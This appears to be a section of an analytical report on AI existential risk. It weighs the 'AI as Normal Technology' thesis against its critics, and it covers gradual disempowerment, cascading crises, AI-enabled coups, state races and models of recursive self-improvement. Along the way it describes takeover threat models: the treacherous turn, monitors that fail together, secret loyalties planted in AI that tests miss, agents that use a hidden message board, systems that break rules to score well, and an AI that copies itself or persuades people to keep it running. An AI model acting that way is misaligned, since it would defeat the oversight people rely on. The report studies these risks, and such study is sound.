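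"AI as Normal Technology" divides the route from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, individuals start to use the products, and in diffusion, organisations, laws and norms adapt. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

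In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that progress is slowed at every stage, from research to adoption. Researchers cluster around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Products must be reliable as well as capable, and a model that passes the bar exam may not be much use to a lawyer, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. People need time to learn what a tool is good for, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, as factories did for electricity.

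These stages also feed back into each other. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better cars could drive in more places and so collect better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round.

Greater intelligence might not help much when other steps are slow. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and one a thousand times more intelligent would save no more time unless it could also shorten the trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also use drug trials as an example of a bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They add that finding a bottleneck should only be the start, since regulators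 might be able to make trials faster.

### Whether adoption will be slow

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in mid-2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's members include Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo. The paper disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can rely on control without alignment, that policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority, and that they needn't prepare for distant ones.

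The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor judged adoption by the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also pointed to a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that a hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to adopt a tool like that, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. When a tool is cheap and clearly useful to the person or firm using it, adoption can bypass institutions almost entirely.

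*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that figures for AI adoption lump together very different uses. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion, because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight without many of them using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

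The surveys are more relevant to forecasts of economic growth than to the risk of takeover. The standard argument for that risk depends on an AI system having access and authority, and the number of users is a poor measure of either. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion, for example, still makes the decision.

The argument also doesn't depend on fast adoption everywhere. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for anyone applying it to existential risk. A single careless organisation could also matter more than the average one. The AI Futures Project's example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its developer briefly withdrew the chatbot, then put it back.

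Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would still limit what a rogue system could reach and prolong its dependence on human workers. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers than office work, though it doesn't think they are insurmountable. In a debate with Kapoor, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project conceded that Kapoor's slower forecast was plausible, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

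### Self-improvement inside a company

AI companies face few of the barriers that slow AI adoption in hospitals. They are lightly regulated, know how to use AI, and can put their newest model to work immediately. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that recursive self-improvement could happen inside a company with very little diffusion. In its 2025 reply, it expected this to happen within two to ten years. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

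Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that the important bottlenecks are external, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This argument works better for economic effects than for loss of control, because companies also deploy AI internally. A system that does a company's research, perhaps before any customer has used it, has access to the company's computers and can influence how the next system turns out.

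The two sides also disagree about how much experience an AI would need. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It argues from this that self-driving cars took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that future AI could learn more efficiently. A reader who has taught motorcycling objected that learners steer correctly in ways nobody taught them, perhaps because evolution gave them much of the skill. Even if an AI learned more from each trial and so needed fewer of them, each trial would take just as long. A study of whether patients survive for five years would still take five years.

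Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, without one moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but says gradual growth can still be extremely fast and therefore dangerous.

Narayanan gave more weight to self-improvement in 2026. The 2025 guide had acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, Narayanan argued that AI would take over any work that people could specify as a task, leaving humans the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. This human bottleneck helps people stay in control.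 "Full" self-improvement could upset that balance, and Narayanan called it a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

That puts Narayanan fairly close to the AI Futures Project on where control could fail, though Narayanan still thinks that self-improvement wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence and that it isn't close. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimated with substantial uncertainty that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration, as reported in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands,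 mostly AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that when AI agents had to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers. They see a growing gap between AI performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers.

### Power and the limits of human skill

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. They think the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, AI is another of the tools through which people have gained power, so like Grace, they compare AI with people who have AI.

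The AI Futures Project uses a joke paper to answer the objection that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence is hard to define. The paper applies the same reasoning to size and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, and it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The analogy refutes the objection, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would bring much more power.

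Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think few real-world tasks reward enormous amounts of calculation the way chess does. Many outcomes contain an "irreducible error" that no forecaster can remove, and they believe people are already close to that limit.

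Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could have, a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A forecast of q has an expected score of 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². Forecasting 60% therefore gives the best possible average score, 0.24, while forecasting 70% gives 0.25. If most political questions were like this, even a superintelligence could barely beat a good human team.

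The formula can't show how far real forecasters are from the best possible q. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It says that in 1980 people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and the political scientist Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who did better. But it admits that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that people might already have reached them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never meant a fixed biological limit, since better polls improve forecasts and AI tools can help human teams. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, argues that evidence has refuted or will soon refute the predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

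Even if both predictions held, they would rule out fewer takeover plans than they seem to. An AI that persuades no better than a good salesperson could still talk to millions of people at once, and it could appeal to their interests by paying them. The comparison with AI-assisted humans also assumes that the humans' AI is on their side. If it shares the hidden goals of the system they are competing against, its help may be worthless.

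### Control, resilience and restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment. Operators can audit systems, monitor them and give them only the access a job requires. A model can't easily detect whether an email it is asked to write is for phishing, so the best defences are in spam filters and web browsers. They also expect people to trust a system with major roles only after it has performed well in minor ones. This would catch an incompetent system, but not one that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to turn against people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

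The AI Futures Project considers control valuable while AI is near human level, partly because it gives people more time, but expects ordinary precautions to fail against a much more capable AI. It illustrates this with computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you unless your enemy is Mossad. The comparison assumes that the attacker is far stronger than the defenders, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. But even intelligence agencies, which have excellent computer security, check whether their own employees are spies, and an organisation that gives an AI broad internal access would have a similar reason to care about its loyalties.

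When AI is already in the wrong hands, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They defended this position in 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was really normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

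Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of AI by a few months unless governments took ever wider powers over research and publishing. In cybersecurity, by contrast, free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to fix the flaws. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it.

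The AI Futures Project doubts that wide proliferation makes it easier to respond to emergencies. For example, a government that needs to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Still, some resilience measures would help against both terrorists and a misaligned AI. A laboratory that refuses a suspicious order, for instance, would hinder either one if it had no other supplier.

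The remaining two points are about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero, as measurements did for an asteroid that briefly had an estimated 2% chance of hitting Earth. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that in early 2020 people wrongly dismissed a pandemic because the case for one rested on unproven assumptions. It adds that even a danger 50 or 100 years away deserves some preparation. Both replies seem to be sound reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't help estimate its size.

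### Whether many systems could act as one

If many AI systems exist, some could watch or oppose the others. The AI Futures Project objects that this fails if all of them are misaligned. In the worst branch of its scenario, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. The group accepts that this defence might work if some systems were aligned.

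The protection gained from using many AI systems depends on how different they are. Suppose ten monitors each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous action. If their failures are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten miss it half the time. A few companies' models underlie many products, so the second case may be closer to reality. Narayanan makes a related point that relying on the same or similar models in research makes ideas more alike.

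AI systems can fail together more easily than they can conspire, because conspiring requires some way to communicate or predict each other, something to gain, and a reason to expect the others to keep the bargain. Operators can restrict communication, though this may not be easy. METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Drexler's bounded services would have little to gain from conspiring, since none has goals that extend beyond its task. His model's safety therefore depends more on these bounds than on the number of systems, and the model loses much of that safety if customers replace the services with long-running agents.

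People could also hand authority to AI without any conspiracy. If a company that lets AI make its decisions moves faster than one whose managers approve every step, the slower company has a reason to stop requiring approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that Narayanan also imagines AI making most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. A person who formally keeps control but almost always accepts the AI's advice may have little control in practice.

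Narayanan and Kapoor answer that institutions shape these incentives. Doctors can't simply defer to a chatbot, because malpractice law and professional codes hold them responsible. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that full automation is only one direction the technology could take, and that developers could put more effort into helping people work with AI. Legal and professional rules can offset competitive pressure when all competitors have to follow them. Rival armies don't share a regulator, so the pressure between them would be much harder to offset.

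### Which steps of the standard argument change

| Step | Bounded services | Slow adoption and outside controls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | Little changed, though it may be a collection of systems | Delayed if research needs outside data or experiments |
| It pursues long-range goals | Much weaker, unless people also build agents | Little changed |
| Those goals conflict with human survival or control | Weaker, since most tasks are narrow | Little changed |
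| It gains access and resources | Weaker, since each task has a budget | Much weaker outside AI companies and armed forces |
| Institutions and rival systems fail to stop it | Weaker if the systems fail independently | Weaker, since people have time to respond |
| The loss is permanent | Little changed | Weaker if society can recover |

In the invented estimates from the start of the report, each step has an 80% chance and the combined chance is 26%. If deploying AI as bounded services halved the chance of long-range goals to 40%, the combined chance would fall to 13%. If slow adoption instead cut the chance of gaining access to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 16%.

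The two models differ more for someone who accepts near-omnipotence. That assumption sets the last three steps to 100%, so slow adoption and outside controls cannot lower them, and the total stays at 51%. Bounded services would still halve the total, to 26%, because Drexler's model mainly changes what AI systems try to do. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue about the obstacles a system would face, so their case depends much more on rejecting near-omnipotence.

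## Social and political accounts in which aligned AI still ends in disaster

Some users of an aligned AI system may want it to do terrible things, and even if every user wants something reasonable, the combined result may be one that nobody would have chosen. The alignment-only assumption is false if either problem could lead to existential catastrophe. Several accounts published since 2024 describe how that could happen, and most of these scenarios don't require superintelligence.

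### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because these systems can't run without people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second kind of influence more important and harder to notice, since nobody has seen a society that didn't need people. Their account requires only that firms, governments and individuals keep choosing machines that are better or cheaper than people, not that any AI seeks power.

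Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have money, usually from doing work that others wanted, and this gives farmers, shippers and cafés a reason to serve them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people plenty of other work. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, people would lose most of their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could use AI instead.

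Besides the competitive pressure on firms to stop requiring human approval, other forces favor replacing people with AI. Employers pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them that have no equivalent for AI. Students may avoid training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Good pay early on might not show that workers are safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete.

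People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose the population stays the same, the economy grows by 20% a year and people's income grows by 3%. After thirty years people are 2.4 times as rich, but the economy is 237 times as large, and their share of it has fallen from 100% to about 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can't afford what they need. If land rents rose in line with the economy, the same share of a person's income would rent only about a hundredth as much land.

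States have depended on people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence with much of the spread of schooling and political rights. Their best evidence is the rentier state. Because it lives on oil or similar income, it needs its citizens less and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It might also do without soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build before the money arrives can apparently survive it.

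Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas spread if they appeal to people or help the communities that hold them, and an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have nobody left to spread it. This limit would disappear if AI systems produced, passed on and consumed most of culture. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm. Culture is the hardest of the three cases to judge because it also shapes what people want.

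Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen even if every AI system did as it was told. It is not obvious why the owners of obedient AI would lose power. Part of the answer is that their interests conflict. A shareholder gains when a company's AI lobbies successfully against a tax, but may lose as a citizen when every company does the same. Owners who slow their systems down to supervise them also lose business to owners who don't. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership offers little protection in times of rapid growth, since England's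 landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But those entrepreneurs were people, and for all of humanity to lose control, the owners would have to lose control of obedient machines. The main support for that step is the claim that an AI-run economy would be too fast and complex to oversee. The account is therefore more convincing about how most people could lose their influence than about how everyone could.

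One account in which aligned AI still ends in disaster requires AI that can replace people in nearly all kinds of work, but no sudden jump in capability. It also assumes that governments would fail to act together and that any firm or country that held back alone would lose ground. People's loss of influence would be permanent because they would no longer have the leverage that their wages, taxes and labour once gave them. In the past, societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but one that ran on AI might not.

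Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since the more burdensome a rule is, the more reason people have to evade it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even in worlds that survive AI's other dangers, and knows of no good solution.

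### Crises that accumulate

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, society may keep working while people lose control of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a society that breaks down. She contrasts the decisive hypothesis, which concerns an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

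Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Much of the AI in this story does what the propagandists, criminals and governments using it want.

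Gradual weakening of a society's vital systems could make collapse much more likely. Suppose a society has five such systems, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, and it collapses if three or more fail in the same year. The chance of that is just under 1%. If AI-related damage raises each system's chance of failing to 30%, the chance of collapse rises to 16%. Tripling the chance of each failure therefore makes collapse about nineteen times as likely. Real failures also set each other off, which would make the increase larger.

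Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic. The engineered pathogens and wars in her scenario might be severe enough to stop survivors from rebuilding, but she doesn't show that they would be. She therefore makes a stronger case for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe.

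In this account, the failure lies mostly with regulators, who each watch one kind of risk and miss how the risks combine. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of sector regulators that share data, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons.

### Whether people would let it happen

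Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster without much opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that all the feedback in them makes matters worse. Real societies also produce negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a response that slows it down.

Fear of AI could change policy well before AI itself changes much else, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it will and withdraw their money. People also organise in response to new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on AI. Jedlička imagines lasting conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost out to it.

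Personal relationships with AI could draw people into both camps. In one controlled study, children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak. Other people may feel that an AI carer or adviser limits their freedom, and psychologists have found that people often resist when they feel a freedom is threatened. Countries will differ too, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI quite differently. Jedlička thinks this makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

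Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Reactions to a forecast of human disempowerment could then keep it from coming true. Some governments had begun to respond to AI risk by late 2026, so the idea is not purely hypothetical.

The critique is right that the two accounts make the path to disempowerment look too smooth. If people can change current incentives, global and permanent disempowerment can't be inferred from those incentives. The suggestion that Kulveit and colleagues overlook resistance is less fair, because they discuss strikes, protests and revolution and explain why they expect each to become weaker.

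The disagreement is mainly about that weakening, and Jedlička's historical examples don't settle it. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had little lasting success even though employers still needed workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose leverage as AI improves, and a late revolt would face a government that no longer needed them as workers or soldiers. Unrest might even speed up that loss of leverage by giving the government a reason to buy more AI surveillance. Differences between countries would help only if the cautious ones could compete with the others, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence.

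Jedlička concedes much of this, including that a state could suppress a revolt and lock its society into one path for decades or permanently. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that have corrected themselves so far never faced anything smarter than people. The critique gives good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome, but it doesn't show that it is unlikely. People would probably have to react while they were still needed.

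### When obedience is the danger

A few people might use AI to take power before any broad reaction could form. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others' help. Officers must pass on orders, soldiers must obey them and officials must keep the country running, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, and the better it followed orders, the more useful it would be to the plotters.

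Aligned AI could help one person or a small group seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the systems could then spread through the army and government before acting on it. Such a system would be misaligned from the point of view of the army that bought it, but aligned with the person who planted the loyalty. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy while everyone else had much weaker ones.

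A coup would require AI that outperforms top human experts in a few such fields, or AI that a government has already put in charge of its security forces. Neither would have to be superintelligent. The AI wouldn't need long-range goals of its own because the plotters would supply them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no goals of its own, since the people behind it did the planning.

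Legislators, courts, company boards and auditors would have to fail to impose limits before the systems were in place. Afterwards the new rulers could be very hard to remove. Dictatorships have usually ended when the dictator died, lost a war or lost the support of the army. AI forces would have no generals to change sides, and a ruler could order them to keep enforcing the same policies after the ruler's death. But a coup in one country leaves the others free, so to become an existential catastrophe it would have to spread, either through similar coups elsewhere or because the country had a decisive strategic advantage. The argument then depends again on a very large gap in power.

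Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Sharing access is hard to reconcile with the central control that Kasirzadeh recommends for decisive risks, because such control could leave very few people in charge of the strongest AI. A coup could also give a misaligned AI an opportunity, because the plotters would have to trust their systems with a great deal of power after removing many of the people who could have checked them.

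### A race between states

A government that fears falling behind a rival has less reason to accept any of these limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American race with China to build superintelligence would be dangerous because China could win, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

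The first two dangers don't require misaligned AI. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even automate its launch decisions, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because governments can't count each other's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might go to war expecting to win. And a government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack first.

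Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the prospect of superintelligence would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect those weapons even against a superintelligence. But states might still go to war over an advantage that neither would have gained. The danger of war depends on how powerful governments believe superintelligence would be, so even people who reject the idea that it would be nearly omnipotent have reason to worry about leaders who accept it. Expectations of advanced AI could therefore start a war, as well as speed up, restrain or stop its development, as Jedlička describes.

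The third danger is partly about alignment. A race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy, and the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race anyway, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down later and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

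A war would require only advanced military AI and frightened governments, though humanity might recover from it. Permanent domination by the winner would require a lasting advantage, and some analysts expect spies to erode any lead. Either outcome would happen only if Washington and Beijing failed to reach an agreement. Rendall and colleagues think there is still time for one, because China doesn't appear to be racing, at least in public, and the United States has loosened its chip export controls. They recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if the two governments couldn't verify limits on development.

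### Whether an aligned superintelligence would solve these problems

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that alignment comes first, because a superintelligence aligned with broad human interests would help with everything else. It might detect a slow loss of influence that people had missed. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster systems. Such help could reduce every danger described above if it arrived early enough and people used it. The reply is stronger if the AI is nearly omnipotent, since hardly any coup or war could succeed against its protection.

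To serve broad human interests, an AI system would have to do more than follow the intentions of its developers or users. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. If a superintelligence were nearly omnipotent and perfectly obedient, whoever commanded it would have nearly unlimited power. Assuming near-omnipotence therefore also strengthens the objection that obedient AI may not serve broad human interests.

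Good intentions would not settle how to share wealth or who should govern. People disagree about both, and greater intelligence may not change that. If a developer decided what counted as the human interest, everyone else would already have lost some of their say. An AI that refused harmful orders would help protect against coups, but it would be harder for its developers to correct if its idea of harm was wrong. An AI that only declines to help is safer in this respect than one that acts to stop people, because if it refuses by mistake, people can still do the job themselves for as long as they know how.

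The invented six-step chain from the standard argument gave a 26% chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in worlds that escape that catastrophe, the dangers that remain even when AI does what it is told add a 10% risk. The total is then about 34%. If alignment research cut the chance of conflicting goals from 80% to 8%, the chain's figure would fall below 3% and the total to about 12%. That would be a large improvement, but nearly four fifths of the remaining risk would come from the dangers that remain even when AI does what it is told.

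### Whether alignment is necessary

A good outcome might not require alignment if people could keep misaligned systems from doing serious damage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could do this with a superintelligence. They say it could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it switched on, or send its code to a weak government with a promise of world domination. They compare humans controlling it to small children controlling an adult, and they quote a description of superintelligence as having the powers people have traditionally attributed to gods.

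If that description is right, alignment is clearly necessary. But the description assumes near-omnipotence without independent justification, and the comparison with children leaves out an AI's early dependence on people for electricity and chips. Still, even fairly ordinary systems could copy themselves, so access controls would have to stop them from reaching other computers.

Weaker AI systems do not always have to be aligned to avoid catastrophe. Some current systems knowingly break rules to score well on a task, and this has not led to a catastrophe. "AI as Normal Technology" depends on controls over AI systems continuing to work. For example, a bank can limit what its AI may spend, and an army can require two officers to approve an attack.

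These checks work only if people keep enforcing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage that. If a rival bank approves loans in seconds, a bank that pays an employee to review each decision is at a disadvantage. It might remove the employee and later raise the AI's spending limit, so a misaligned system could become dangerous without becoming more capable. Checks that one agency controls also don't protect against the people who run that agency.

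Alignment, if it lasted, would need less constant enforcement than limits on access. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might not last, particularly if aligned systems had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Limits on access would still help then, because they would give people a chance to notice that a system had changed before it could do much harm.

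## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

Narayanan and the AI Futures Project agree that self-improvement inside an AI company could prove slower forecasts wrong, but they disagree about how likely it is. Mathematical models can narrow that disagreement a little. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but the models don't support that certainty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even after AI had taken over all AI research, if ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

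### The feedback equation and its threshold

Most of the models adapt an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, write it this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research work. The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to extra work, and β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves.

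In most industries, research effort E grows only when somebody hires more researchers. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. The equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant, and the outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which adds enough AI researchers to make the next doubling faster than the last, even without new chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.

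Small differences in r matter a lot. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, and nine would take about seven and a half years.

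The available estimates of r don't rule out either case. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above the threshold. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gave higher odds to the feedback loops that run through chips, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. Those loops would probably be slower because they involve building things.

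The estimates may also be too high or too low. The historical data come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, and some software improvements help only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when a developer has a lot of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. If chip supply stopped growing, r would be lower than these data indicate. The estimates could be too low because most leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training run, and none accounts for the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, far below what an explosion would involve.

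Cunningham and colleagues look for the same threshold in data on how much more useful each new model is to researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on it. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

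Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity rose fourfold while the company's models improved by about 16 points, and 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of slightly more than ninefold over those 16 points would have met the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

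### How bottlenecks change the result

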